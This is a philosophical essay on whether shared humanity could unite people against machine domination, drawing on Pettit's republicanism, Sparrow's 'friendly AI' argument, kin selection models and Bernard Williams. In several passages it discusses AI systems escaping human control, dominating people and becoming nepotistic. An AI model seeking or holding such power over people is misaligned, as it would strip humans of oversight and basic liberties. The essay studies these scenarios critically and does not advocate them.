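# Shared Humanity as the Basis of a Coalition Against Machine Domination

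## What it would mean for humans to unite against machines

US president Ronald Reagan made a well-known statement of the idea that humans would drop their quarrels if something non-human threatened them all. On 21 September 1987 he told the United Nations General Assembly "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" in the face of an alien threat. His aides had tried to talk him out of such lines, according to The Fiscal Times' *Ronald Reagan, 1987* (2013), and this one confused many of the delegates. In the Reagan Library's text (1987), the line comes near the end, after long passages against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and the Sandinista government of Nicaragua. Reagan then asked whether war was not an alien force already among the nations.

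People now make the same claim about artificial intelligence. On 5 September 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told an audience at the Telluride Film Festival that "the aliens are here". He meant AI, and he wanted the United States and China to cooperate as rival powers do in invasion films, as the International Business Times' *Bill Gates Says 'The Aliens Are Here'* reports. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, the columnist Thomas Friedman expects AI to force the two countries to work together even while they compete. Mark Beall's talk on military readiness, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, describes a race of humanity against its own creations alongside the more familiar race between nations.

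The comparison with an alien invasion appeals because an AI system that escaped human control would threaten Beijing as much as Washington, and would belong to no nation, class or religion. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that humans are making AI themselves, as Gates's fellow panellist Tristan Harris immediately noticed. Unlike an invading fleet, AI has human shareholders, engineers and customers, some of whom may benefit from its rise.

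Whether shared humanity could keep people united against AI that came to rule them depends on the meaning of several terms that people tend to conflate in everyday speech.

### Species, humanity, solidarity, coalition

*Species membership* is the biological fact of belonging to *Homo sapiens*. A laboratory can establish it from a drop of blood, regardless of how anyone feels about the person. *Shared humanity* is the everyday, value-laden idea of being a fellow human. Someone who complains that a hospital did not treat her father "like a human being" is appealing to this idea. The two concepts usually apply to the same individuals, but they don't have to. Speakers who appeal to "humanity" often rely on the biology for certainty and on the everyday idea for persuasive force, without settling whether the biology supports the everyday idea.

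*Solidarity* is readiness to act with others and make sacrifices for them because of a shared identity, cause or condition, as when villagers band together to rebuild after a fire. Philosophers disagree about what else solidarity requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023) surveys their views. For Philippe Van Parijs, it is enough that a cyclist helps another cyclist onto a train because she sees him as "one of us". Tommie Shelby wants a bond strong enough to produce collective action, so he also requires special concern, shared values or goals, loyalty and mutual trust. Andrea Sangiovanni goes further and treats solidarity as a kind of joint action, in which people commit themselves to overcoming some adversity together and to sharing one another's fates. His account has trouble with the case of the young Simone Weil, who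 gave up sugar because soldiers at the front had none. It seems odd to deny that she acted in solidarity, even though she acted alone.

The definition used here is closest to the one in Forst's *Solidarity* (2021). Forst argues that people expect solidarity of one another precisely when it goes against their narrow self-interest. A person who resists machines only as long as it requires no sacrifice has not yet shown solidarity. Forst also holds that solidarity is morally neutral, since a Mafia family depends on it too. So even if humans did stand together against machines, that alone would not show that they were standing together for something good.

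A *coalition* is a set of agents who coordinate their actions toward a goal. People waiting at a bus stop are only a category, because they merely have something in common, but they would become a coalition if they agreed to petition the bus company. A classroom example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) shows why coordination matters. The students may all despise their professor, and together they could drive him from the room, but until they organise, each would be foolish to charge the lectern because they have no reason to think the others would follow.

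The political theorist Frank Lovett uses the term "latent team" for a group that falls between the crowd and the organised group. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The diners have made no agreement, but each can count on the others and on the staff to help put him out. The world's eight billion people are at present a category. In these terms, Reagan and Gates predict that a common threat would make them behave like the diners rather than the students.

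### Domination by machines and by their owners

The philosopher Philip Pettit did much to revive the Roman idea of liberty as independence from a master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that a person is dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, whether or not the agent ever does so. This definition doesn't require the cruelty that the word "domination" suggests in ordinary speech. An agent interferes by removing one of the person's options, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

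Pettit's everyday example is an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer lets the worker say anything at election time, the worker still speaks by the employer's permission. Pettit gave a historical case in an interview with Persuasion. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared at the same time that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists objected to Parliament having that power over them, even when it treated them kindly.

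Almost anyone could interfere with almost anyone else in some trivial way, so Pettit treats domination as a serious complaint only when it involves power over basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and managing one's own affairs. People have enough protection for these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law provides much of this protection, and social norms can provide some. Because domination depends on power rather than feelings, a person can be dominated without knowing it.

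*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's account to AI. Most writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) ask how to make it well disposed toward people. Sparrow argues that this would not be enough, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. On this view, *machine domination*, the domination of humans by AI systems themselves, does not require a hostile machine. The Human Progress essay *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* asks why an AI would want to dominate anyone, given that natural selection did not shape it. That is a fair question about extermination, but on Pettit's account an AI with no desire to dominate people could still dominate them, as long as it had the power.

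Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly AI even if it consulted them and acted only as they wished. His reason is that citizens are free under a government partly because they can overthrow it as a last resort, and a superintelligence could by assumption defeat any such attempt. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) similarly argues that legislators can tolerate an independent central bank because they can change its mandate. But when a machine's power comes from its superior ability, a formal right to override it is worth little, because people may be unable to use it.

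Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, challenges Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. God too would have power over human choices that no human could check, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion, which would require them to give up one of the premises. The parallel gives some reason to doubt that domination should always be avoided. It is less reassuring about actual machines, because philosophers can define God as perfectly good, but engineers would have to build that goodness into an AI and then find a way to know they had succeeded.

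It is harder to say whether a machine can dominate at all on Pettit's account, because he requires the dominator to be an agent that is aware of its power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's view that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate, and that automated government might even reduce domination under the right conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where software sets workloads and cuts the hours of anyone who falls short, with no means of appeal. A follower of Pettit would say that the firm dominates the workers through the software. AI systems that pursue goals over many steps come closer to meeting his condition than a scheduling program does, but whether they are aware of their power in the sense he intends remains open. Niko Kolodny, the critic whom Pettit is answering, centres his own theory on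 inferiority to another *person*. An AI could not make anyone its inferior in that sense, but Kolodny also objects to subjection to "alien power", which seems to fit the case well enough.

Rule by machines differs from rule by people who own machines, and many observers think the second is the one to fear. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some humans using it to oppress others. Hamilton argues that technology companies already hold unaccountable power over their users and elections through their algorithms.

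The sides in the conflict depend on whether AI systems or their owners rule. If AI systems ruled, every human would be subject to them, including their former owners, and the conflict would be between humans and machines. If owners ruled, the conflict would be among humans, and appealing to human unity would mean asking the warehouse workers to side with the firm. Rule by owners could also turn into rule by machines, since a company might hold power through its AI systems for years and then lose control of them. During those years, a campaign for "humanity" could help the owners by drawing attention away from their power.

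### "We are the same" and "we want the same thing"

Solidarity can rest on identity or on a cause. Forst notes that the two often go together but don't have to, since a person can take up the cause of the working class without being a worker. Scholz came to the subject of *Political Solidarity* as a volunteer with no experience of oppression. She wondered how people like her could be in solidarity with the oppressed if solidarity meant a shared history or consciousness. She answers that political solidarity forms around opposition to an injustice.

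Social movements have argued for decades over what should unite their members. In the women's movement, the choice was between what women have in common and a commitment to feminism. Critics of the first option object that lists of "women's experience" tended to describe only white, middle-class women. In the debate over Black solidarity in the United States, some nationalists called for a common culture, while Shelby and others thought the shared experience of racism was enough. Shelby's position suggests a middle course for humans, who might unite around their shared exposure to the power of machines without settling what else they have in common.

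Identity has one advantage in that it can lie dormant until people are attacked. *Three Kinds of Race-Related Solidarity* describes a hypothetical Asian-American student who feels no sense of community with the other Asian Americans on her campus and does not socialise with them, but who goes to the protest meeting after a hate incident. Reagan suggested something similar when he said that an outside threat might make people "recognize this common bond", as if the bond already exists and the threat only reveals it. But the student's attacker singles out Asian Americans as such. A machine that gained power gradually, and treated different groups of people very differently along the way, might never target anyone simply as a human.

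Current arguments for cooperation between the United States and China mostly appeal to a shared cause. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, points to both countries' strong interest in AI safety. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* suggests that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. Neither argument requires Americans and Chinese to feel kinship. Other appeals combine cause and kinship, such as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions, Christian groups and AI safety organisations endorsed with a common aim.

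Who belongs to the coalition depends on whether it is based on identity or on a cause. A coalition of identity includes every human, even the owners of AI companies and people who would welcome rule by machines, and excludes all machines, even helpful ones. A coalition of cause includes whoever opposes machine domination. An AI system that helped restrain other AI systems could in principle join it, but a human who preferred to be ruled by AI could not.

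A shared human identity may also protect people whom a bargain based on interests would leave out. In the forum post *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, which quotes Reagan's remark, Brit raises the possibility that great powers will cooperate on AI at the expense of smaller countries. A country with no chips, no laboratories and no significant army has little to offer in such a bargain, but its people share the humanity on which the coalition would be based.

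### The argument in five premises

The case for a coalition built on shared humanity, and not merely on a common interest, can take the form of five premises:

1. Humans share a biological identity that marks them off from machines.
2. It gives them reason to side with one another.
3. It can move them to do so.
4. Appealing to it does no wrong grave enough to rule it out.
5. A coalition built on it would hold against quarrels and offers.

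If all five premises are true, humans can form a lasting coalition against machine domination based on their shared humanity, and may rightly do so. The argument needs every premise, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another, because they answer different kinds of question. Premise 1 concerns biology, premise 2 what people have reason to do, premise 3 what actually motivates them, premise 4 what is permissible, and premise 5 how a group behaves under strain.

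Premise 1 looks the safest, but it can fail if "human" in the relevant sense does not mean the biological category. Biology also draws its sharpest line between living things and machines, which puts cows on the same side as humans.

Premise 2 can fail even if premise 1 holds. People with blood type O share a biological trait, but nobody thinks they owe one another loyalty for that reason. A defender of premise 2 has to explain why sharing a species is different, as the English philosopher Bernard Williams tried to do with a story about an alien takeover.

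Premise 3 fails if people have a reason but don't act on it. Many people who agree that they should give to famine relief, for example, give nothing. Premise 4 fails if the appeal works by wronging someone. War propaganda has often united a nation by teaching it to despise another, and a movement for humans might likewise teach its members to despise people it judged to be on the machines' side.

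A union organiser would worry most about premise 5. Strikers who have a good cause, are loyal to each other and have done nothing wrong may still break ranks if the employer privately offers some of them a raise. AI systems, or their owners, would have a great deal to offer members of a human coalition.

Five plausible premises can lead to a doubtful conclusion. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, and the premises are probably not independent. A sense of shared humanity strong enough to move people (premise 3) would presumably help hold the coalition together (premise 5). But it might also make premise 4 harder to maintain, if the appeals that move people most portray the other side as less than human.

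If one of the premises fails, people may still unite against machine domination simply because each of them objects to having a master, much as Wong wants China and the United States to do. But they could no longer claim that being human binds them, so they would lose a reason to stand by members who have nothing to offer in return.

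## Biological kinship and the evolution of group favouritism

Most philosophers of biology think that no inner feature makes an organism a member of its species. Most people, if asked what humans share and machines lack, would point to such a feature, such as human DNA or a human brain. The first premise would be easy to defend if this popular view were right.

### Species as lineages

In "On Human Nature" (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that species don't have essences. Gold is a standard example of a kind that does, because every gold atom has 79 protons, no other atom does, and that number explains how gold behaves. Natural selection, however, works on differences between members of a species, so variation among them is normal rather than a flaw. A trait that is universal now could be rare in a hundred thousand years without the species having ended. Even today, the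 traits usually proposed as distinctively human fail the test, since newborns can't speak or reason, some adults never will, and other animals use tools. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *What's Left of Human Nature?*, a review of a book by the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, credits Hull with starting a new phase of the debate. According to the review, biology since Darwin has given people reason to reject both a common inner essence and the idea that some features belong to all humans and only to humans.

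Devitt (2018), in *Historical biological essentialism*, reports a consensus that the essence of a species is wholly relational, and in particular historical. On this view, an animal is a wolf because of its ancestry. An animal on another planet that matched a wolf gene for gene would not be a wolf, just as a perfect double of a Habsburg prince would not be a Habsburg. Devitt himself disagrees and defends an essence that is partly intrinsic (Devitt 2023). He must therefore explain how the members of a species can share it when their genes, bodies and development all vary. If he is right, humans share more than ancestry, but few philosophers of biology have adopted his view.

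Hull didn't think that the loss of a human essence threatened human rights. He suggested that people who worked so hard to prove that all humans are essentially the same should instead explain why humans must be the same to have rights. A coalition might not need a human essence either.

The lineage view still separates humans from machines, because no machine has human parents. So premise 1 holds, but it now means only that humans are one branch of the tree of life, as wolves are another.

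### Neanderthals, implants and uploads

Even in terms of ancestry, the boundary of the species is not sharp everywhere. Neanderthals split from the ancestors of modern humans several hundred thousand years ago but later had children with them, so most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Biologists who define a species by the ability to interbreed can count Neanderthals as *Homo sapiens*, though those who define it as a separate branch of descent usually don't. A coalition against machines would probably accept Neanderthals without waiting for biologists to settle the question.

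Genetic modification also makes it harder to say who is human. A woman whose parents had a thousand of her genes edited before birth would still be their daughter, and so still human on the lineage view. If her descendants had children only with one another for long enough, they would become a separate species, though no one could say which generation was the first. On a partly intrinsic view like Devitt's, drastic editing might in principle make a person non-human immediately.

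A brain implant, like a pacemaker, does not change a person's ancestry. Members of a human coalition might have good reason to worry about a colleague whose implant ran an AI company's software, but their worry would be about who controlled him, not his species.

An uploaded mind would be a computer program that reproduced someone's brain closely enough to carry on her memories and character. Nobody has made one. It would have no cells or biological parents, so it would not be a *Homo sapiens* even if it remembered having a mother. If copying information counted as descent, an upload would descend from a human, but language models would arguably have human ancestry too, because companies train them on human writing. Premise 1 would then no longer distinguish humans from machines.

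Ancestry is a clear test of who counts as human for nearly everyone alive today. Where it gives an odd result, people seem to rely instead on the everyday concept of the human, which Bernard Williams appealed to when defending loyalty to the species.

### Hamilton's rule

Parents make sacrifices for their children, a familiar example of loyalty based on shared ancestry. Politicians who speak of the "human family" hope to extend this loyalty to everyone. Evolutionary theory explains why relatives help one another, so it can also help determine how closely related people must be for that explanation to apply.

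Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's lifetime number of offspring and raises someone else's, whatever the motive. Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, gives the example of a lion with bad teeth, which chews slowly and so leaves more of the kill for the rest of the pride. A gene for bad teeth ought to disappear, since its carriers eat less. But the other lions at the kill may be close relatives, and close relatives are likely to carry the same gene. The English biologist William Hamilton (1964) worked out when the gain to relatives outweighs the loss to the altruist. His result, which biologists call Hamilton's rule, is that a gene for altruism spreads when

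*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the actor gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between the two. Full siblings have an *r* of 0.5, the same as parent and child. A gene that makes its carrier give up one offspring for a full sibling will spread only if the sibling gains more than two. A half-sibling, with an *r* of 0.25, would have to gain more than four, and a first cousin, with an *r* of 0.125, more than eight.

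It is tempting to continue down the list and conclude that a big enough benefit could justify a sacrifice for any human at all, since all humans are distant cousins. This is a mistake, because *r* is not the share of genes that two individuals have in common. It is a measure of how much likelier than average the recipient is to carry the actor's gene. Pizzari and Foster (2008), in *Sperm Sociality*, give the formula

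*r* = (*p*<sub>R</sub> − *p*) / (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*)

where *p*<sub>R</sub>, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p* are the frequencies of the gene among recipients, among actors and in the whole population. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, each equally common. Two unrelated people have the same version half the time, while sisters have it three quarters of the time. If the actor's own frequency is 1, relatedness between sisters is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. For a random member of the population it is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), which is zero. Then *rb* is zero too, and no benefit, however large, covers even a tiny cost.

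Suppose a gene makes people give up one child so that a randomly chosen stranger can have ten more. Strangers with and without the gene are equally likely to receive the ten children, but only people with the gene lose one. Boyd and Schonmann (2019) explain in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* that help given at random leaves the relative fitness of the genes unchanged, while the cost always falls on the altruists.

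The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected in 1978 that any two humans share more than 99 per cent of their genes, so selection ought to favour kindness to everyone. Dawkins replies by imagining a population of universal altruists, who help anyone, joined by a few kin altruists, who help only close relatives. The universal altruists help both types, but the kin altruists mostly help other kin altruists, so the gene for kin altruism spreads until it takes over. If the population starts out full of kin altruists instead, a few universal altruists fail to spread because their help goes to their rivals.

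Even very close genetic similarity is not enough for self-sacrifice to evolve if everyone nearby is equally similar. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* (Krupp and Maciejewski, 2022) describes a case in which an actor and a recipient have an 80 per cent chance of carrying the same gene, but so do all the neighbours with whom they compete for room to breed. Relatedness is therefore zero, and selection favours no sacrifice.

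Relatedness can also arise without family ties. Dawkins imagined a gene that gave its carriers a green beard and made them kind to anyone else who had one. Among humans, a human face can't identify carriers of such a gene, because people without the gene have human faces too.

People can still care about strangers, as blood donors do every day. Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, not what a person can come to value, and *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) allows that biologists can reasonably disagree about what the rule's most general form explains. But people who appeal to the human family can't support that appeal with the evolutionary explanation of family loyalty, because that explanation depends on treating relatives better than other humans.

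### Would machines make all humans kin?

One reply is that if relatedness depends on the population average, adding machines to the population should change it. Suppose that half of the agents competing for the world's resources are machines, and take a gene that every human carries and no machine does. The gene's average frequency is now 0.5, so relatedness between any two humans is, on paper, (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1, the same as between identical twins.

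Something similar happens in nature. When a female mates with just one male, his sperm compete only with each other, and Pizzari and Foster put their relatedness at zero. If she also mates with a second male, two sperm from the first are more alike genetically than two picked at random from all the competing sperm, so their relatedness becomes positive and selection can favour sperm that help each other. Wood mouse sperm hook together into trains of hundreds, which swim faster than single sperm, but more than half of the sperm in a train lose the ability to fertilise an egg. This may be altruism, though Pizzari and Foster point out that joining a train may also improve each sperm's own chance of fertilising an egg, despite the risk of losing that ability.

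The comparison fails because rival sperm compete to put their own versions of the same genes into the same eggs, whereas machines have no versions of human genes to pass on. A new gene for helping any human against the machines would benefit carriers and non-carriers alike, but only the carriers would bear the burden of helping. The calculation came out at 1 because it used a gene that every human already has, and such a gene can't become more common among humans. Natural selection also takes many generations to shape behaviour, and people have been building AI for about three.

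If the reply were sound, it would also apply to machines. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AIs would have far more kinship with one another than with people, and that kin selection would therefore make them nepotistic. Dawkins's remarks on lizards that reproduce without sex give some reason to doubt this. A whole population of these lizards consists of copies of one female, so their relatedness is 1. But he sees no reason to expect great altruism from them, because they inherited their genes from an ordinary lizard with no special tendency to help. Copies of an AI model would likewise need something in their training or later selection to make them loyal to each other.

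### Two simulations of group loyalty

People make sacrifices for groups much larger than a family, such as nations. Two computer models from the 2000s suggest how such loyalty could evolve, and in both it extends only to members of the group.

The political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published the simpler model in 2006. Their agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each has one of four colours and two inherited rules, which determine whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and whether it helps neighbours of other colours. An ethnocentric agent helps only its own colour, a humanitarian helps everyone, a selfish agent helps no one, and a traitor helps only other colours. Giving help lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by one percentage point, and receiving it raises the chance by three. Offspring settle next to their parents and usually inherit their colour and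 rules. After 2,000 rounds, about 76 per cent of the agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev examine in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?* why humanitarians are less common even though they cooperate just as well among themselves. Interactions at the borders between colours suggest part of the answer. When a red humanitarian lives next to a blue ethnocentric, the humanitarian loses one point by helping its neighbour, which gains three points and gives nothing back.

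Critics doubt that the model has much to do with ethnic groups. Because offspring settle beside their parents, a neighbour of the same colour is probably a relative, so much of the favouritism may be kin selection. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, concludes that the model does little to advance the understanding of ethnocentrism. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that agents evolve to cooperate even more when groups are removed from the model. This suggests that cooperation may not require outsiders, but agents in the model meet only their neighbours.

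*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) presents the other model, in which group favouritism evolves through war. The model is meant to resemble human life before about 7,000 years ago. Each agent is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight. Altruists also give up 0.01 each round to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares, and tolerant agents gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Within any group, altruists and parochial agents therefore do worse than tolerant non-altruists.

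*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a simulation that starts with 20 groups of 26 agents, all tolerant and selfish, and runs for 50,000 generations. Groups meet in pairs, and the chance of a hostile meeting is one minus the product of their tolerant fractions. The chance that hostility turns into war equals the difference between their fractions of fighters. Suppose fighters make up 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, and everyone else is tolerant. The chance of hostility is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76 per cent, and a hostile meeting leads to war one time in five. The stronger group wins 60 per cent of these wars and the rest are draws. In every war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If a group loses, half of its survivors also die, and the winners' offspring replace the dead.

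Over the long run, the population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, only 4 per cent of agents were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Neither altruism nor parochialism could have survived alone, but together they helped groups win wars, which spread both traits. The warlike condition required only 3.6 per cent of the population to die in war each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans. Shifts from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, which Choi and Bowles call very rapid.

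A war against machines would not have the same effect on humanity as a whole. Parochial altruism spreads in the model because groups with many fighters repeatedly replace groups with few. Humanity is a single group, so this selection between human groups could not occur. Choi and Bowles also found that parochial altruists became rarer as groups grew larger and as more agents moved between them, and humanity is the largest possible human group.

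They acknowledge that they have no evidence that genes for parochialism or altruism exist, only an argument that such genes could have evolved together. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, report that most scholars now find the biological reading of the model implausible. Their study instead tested a cultural reading, in which conflict changes people's preferences within a lifetime or a few generations. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people who lived near hostile neighbours were more generous to their own side than people in the interior, but no more biased against the enemy. Americans, however, favoured their own side slightly more when they faced the group with which they saw the most conflict. The original model cannot account for this difference, because its agents are hostile either to all outsiders or to none.

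### Boundaries that people can redraw

Favouritism does not attach to anything deep in either model. Hammond and Axelrod's colours are arbitrary. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, a quarter of each group moves away every generation, and fighters who migrate fight for whichever group they have joined. Choi and Bowles add that teaching and chance exposure can easily redirect or override real people's parochialism. Bowles made a less comfortable point to Conner (2008), in *With Love Comes War*, that group boundaries very easily become a matter of contest.

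People can redraw the boundaries of their groups, so they might come to include all humans and exclude machines. But Americans could just as well include their own AI systems and exclude the Chinese and theirs. Nothing in the evolutionary evidence gives species priority over nation or church as a boundary. Machines can also display many of the markers people use to recognise members of their group. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea that Choi and Bowles cite, people strongly favoured speakers of their own language, and a chatbot can speak almost any language.

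Kin altruism can be misdirected in a similar way. Dawkins stresses that animals follow rough rules instead of calculating relatedness. A bird may follow the rule of feeding anything that squawks in its nest, for example, and cuckoos exploit such rules.

### Mortal bodies

Shared humanity can also be based on the body rather than ancestry, since humans fall ill, grow old, depend on one another for care, and die. The philosopher Evan Selinger builds on this idea in his 2025 essay *Seeking Existential Solidarity in the Age of AI*, published on the Blog of the APA. He coins the term "existential solidarity" for the comfort of hearing from other people who can speak to one's own struggles and who also have fragile, mortal bodies.

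Selinger's main example is *Love's Work*, the memoir the British philosopher Gillian Rose wrote while dying of ovarian cancer. ChatGPT easily produced an aphorism about love that resembled her best lines. Selinger argues that ChatGPT's version doesn't come from anyone's experience, because the program has never loved or lost anyone. He finds the same comfort in fiction, as long as the writer has suffered. James Baldwin said Dostoevsky and Dickens had taught him that his torments connected him with everyone who had ever lived, and Selinger notes that Baldwin named the authors rather than their characters.

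Vulnerability is a better criterion than ancestry in some of the hard cases. A Neanderthal would have qualified however taxonomists classified the species, and so would a person with edited genes or a brain implant, as long as they could still suffer and die. An upload with backup copies might not qualify, which at least gives a reason for treating it differently. Having a body that can suffer also matters more obviously to a person than having a place on a family tree.

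But cows also have fragile, mortal bodies. Selinger's account excludes them only by also requiring the ability to speak to human struggles, which brings back a test that newborns would fail. His subject is also writing and consolation, not politics. A reader can take comfort in Rose's memoir without sacrificing anything, whereas the solidarity a coalition needs requires people to make sacrifices for others. Shared mortality might even lead people to side with the machines, since someone afraid of dying has a strong reason to support whoever offers a cure.

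Selinger also admits that bots already comfort people and make them feel seen, and he expects the market to produce more bots that act as if they had hard lives to share. A person who responds to the appearance of a shared struggle can be fooled, much as a bird is fooled into raising a cuckoo's chick.

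## Bernard Williams's case for loyalty to the human species

Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought that humans have a reason to side with one another, and that they act on it every day without spelling it out. Shared ancestry alone does not supply that reason. He argued for this view in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from the last years of his life. "Prejudice" is his opponents' word. In the University of Oregon's notice for the lecture, also titled *The Human Prejudice*, Williams says that philosophers who compare special concern for humans to racism are projecting human attitudes onto the universe. He offers no formula for weighing humans against other creatures, which is consistent with his view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), that ethical life is too untidy for any systematic theory.

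### Mattering to the universe and mattering to us

Some Renaissance writers celebrated the dignity of man, while Luther thought man hideously fallen, but both assumed that humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Williams thinks this assumption is dead or dying, and that people who feel crushed by the size of the universe haven't quite given it up. Bertrand Russell wrote gloomily about the tininess of the earth, though his friend Frank Ramsey said the size of the universe impressed him less. Williams argues that humans can't fail a test of cosmic significance if there is no such test.

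People who put humans first may mean only that humans are more important to them, not that humans are more important than other creatures in an absolute sense. Similarly, a mother can put her son first without thinking he is the most important boy in the world.

Critics reply that this is too weak to justify anything. A racist might also say "he's one of us" about a white man, so the phrase seems to need some further reason behind it. Williams answers that few racists actually thought "he's black" was reason enough. Mostly they discriminated without giving any reason or, when someone demanded one, made false claims about the intelligence or morals of black people.

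"It's a human being" seems to be enough reason to help. When people hear that there are human beings inside a burning building, they send help without asking what the occupants are like. They could cite language, literature or technology as a further reason, since no other animal has these to nearly the same degree. But Williams doubts that this would strengthen the case, because it is hard to see what literature has to do with why people eat pigs and not each other.

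Williams concedes that this difference doesn't clear humans of prejudice. A critic could say that a bias nobody can give a reason for must be especially deep, and that people express it so openly because no animal can ask them to justify it.

### Whether personism does better

Personists judge moral status by capacities such as self-awareness and rationality instead of species, and they assess each individual separately. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who did most to popularise the word "speciesism", accepts that, by this standard, an embryo is not yet a person and someone with severe dementia may no longer be one.

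Williams asks why these capacities should count if being human does not. A personist might answer that people prize them, but people also give weight to being human, so this answer favours neither side. Or she might say that a world with rational beings is simply better than one without them. Williams thinks this brings back the cosmic point of view, as if rationality mattered to the universe itself. He concludes that the personist's position is no better justified than that of someone who says "she's human".

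Singer appeals to suffering more than to rationality. Utilitarians like him often imagine an ideal observer who knows of all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. By that standard, ordinary sympathy looks distorted because it favours the near and the familiar. Williams thinks that taking on every creature's suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on that experience would annihilate the planet.

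Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams and quotes the replies of two critics, Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Both point out that the observer would take on all the happiness as well, and might find life on Earth worth continuing. Grau responds with a scene from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a happy world if doing so required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not, and Grau suspects that the observer would feel much the same, however much joy there was. But as Grau admits, refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that already exists, where most people would like to go on living.

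The philosopher Ned Hettinger questions Williams's main argument in his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice"*. He asks why someone who thinks a pig's pain matters as much as a child's should be accused of taking a cosmic point of view, when she is also judging from a human one. Singer borrows the phrase "the point of view of the universe" from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, but Thomas Nagel, reviewing Singer's work in The New York Review of Books in 2010, reads it as a metaphor for the human capacity for impartial concern.

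If Hettinger and Nagel are right, both sides argue from a human point of view, and Williams has shown only that neither has a deeper foundation than the other. That still helps premise 2, the claim that a shared identity gives humans reason to side with one another. A person who feels loyal to humanity doesn't have to give up that loyalty just because she can't derive it from something more basic. But the argument doesn't show that someone without this loyalty is making a mistake.

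### The aliens

People rarely have to state their loyalty to the species, because no other creature can argue with them about it. Williams says the only question about animals is how humans should treat them. He therefore imagines aliens with advanced technology and rules of their own, who can communicate with humans to some extent.

If the aliens are hostile, the moral question is easy. Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights at all, though Robert Nozick had argued that people who claim a right to eat less intelligent animals must grant the same right to sufficiently clever aliens. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that in fighting off a tiger he defended himself, not his right. Reagan's alien threat and the one in the film *Independence Day*, which Williams calls puerile, are both easy cases.

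Williams then supposes a harder case, in which the aliens are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seethe with what seem to be worms. They want to live with humans at close quarters, and they may also want to make the world more disgusting by human standards. Humans would take little comfort from a philosopher telling them that disgust is not a moral objection.

In the most difficult version, the aliens are moderately good-looking, extremely kind and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. Long experience has taught them that too much species self-assertion or cultural autonomy makes a society unstable. They will therefore painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and of as many cultural and other peculiarities as necessary. Williams asks whether the opponents of speciesism would want people to join these aliens on principle, not merely because resistance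 was hopeless.

These managers resemble the friendly superintelligence that Sparrow compared to a kind pet owner. But they would also change what their subjects are like, so there might eventually be nobody left who minded being managed.

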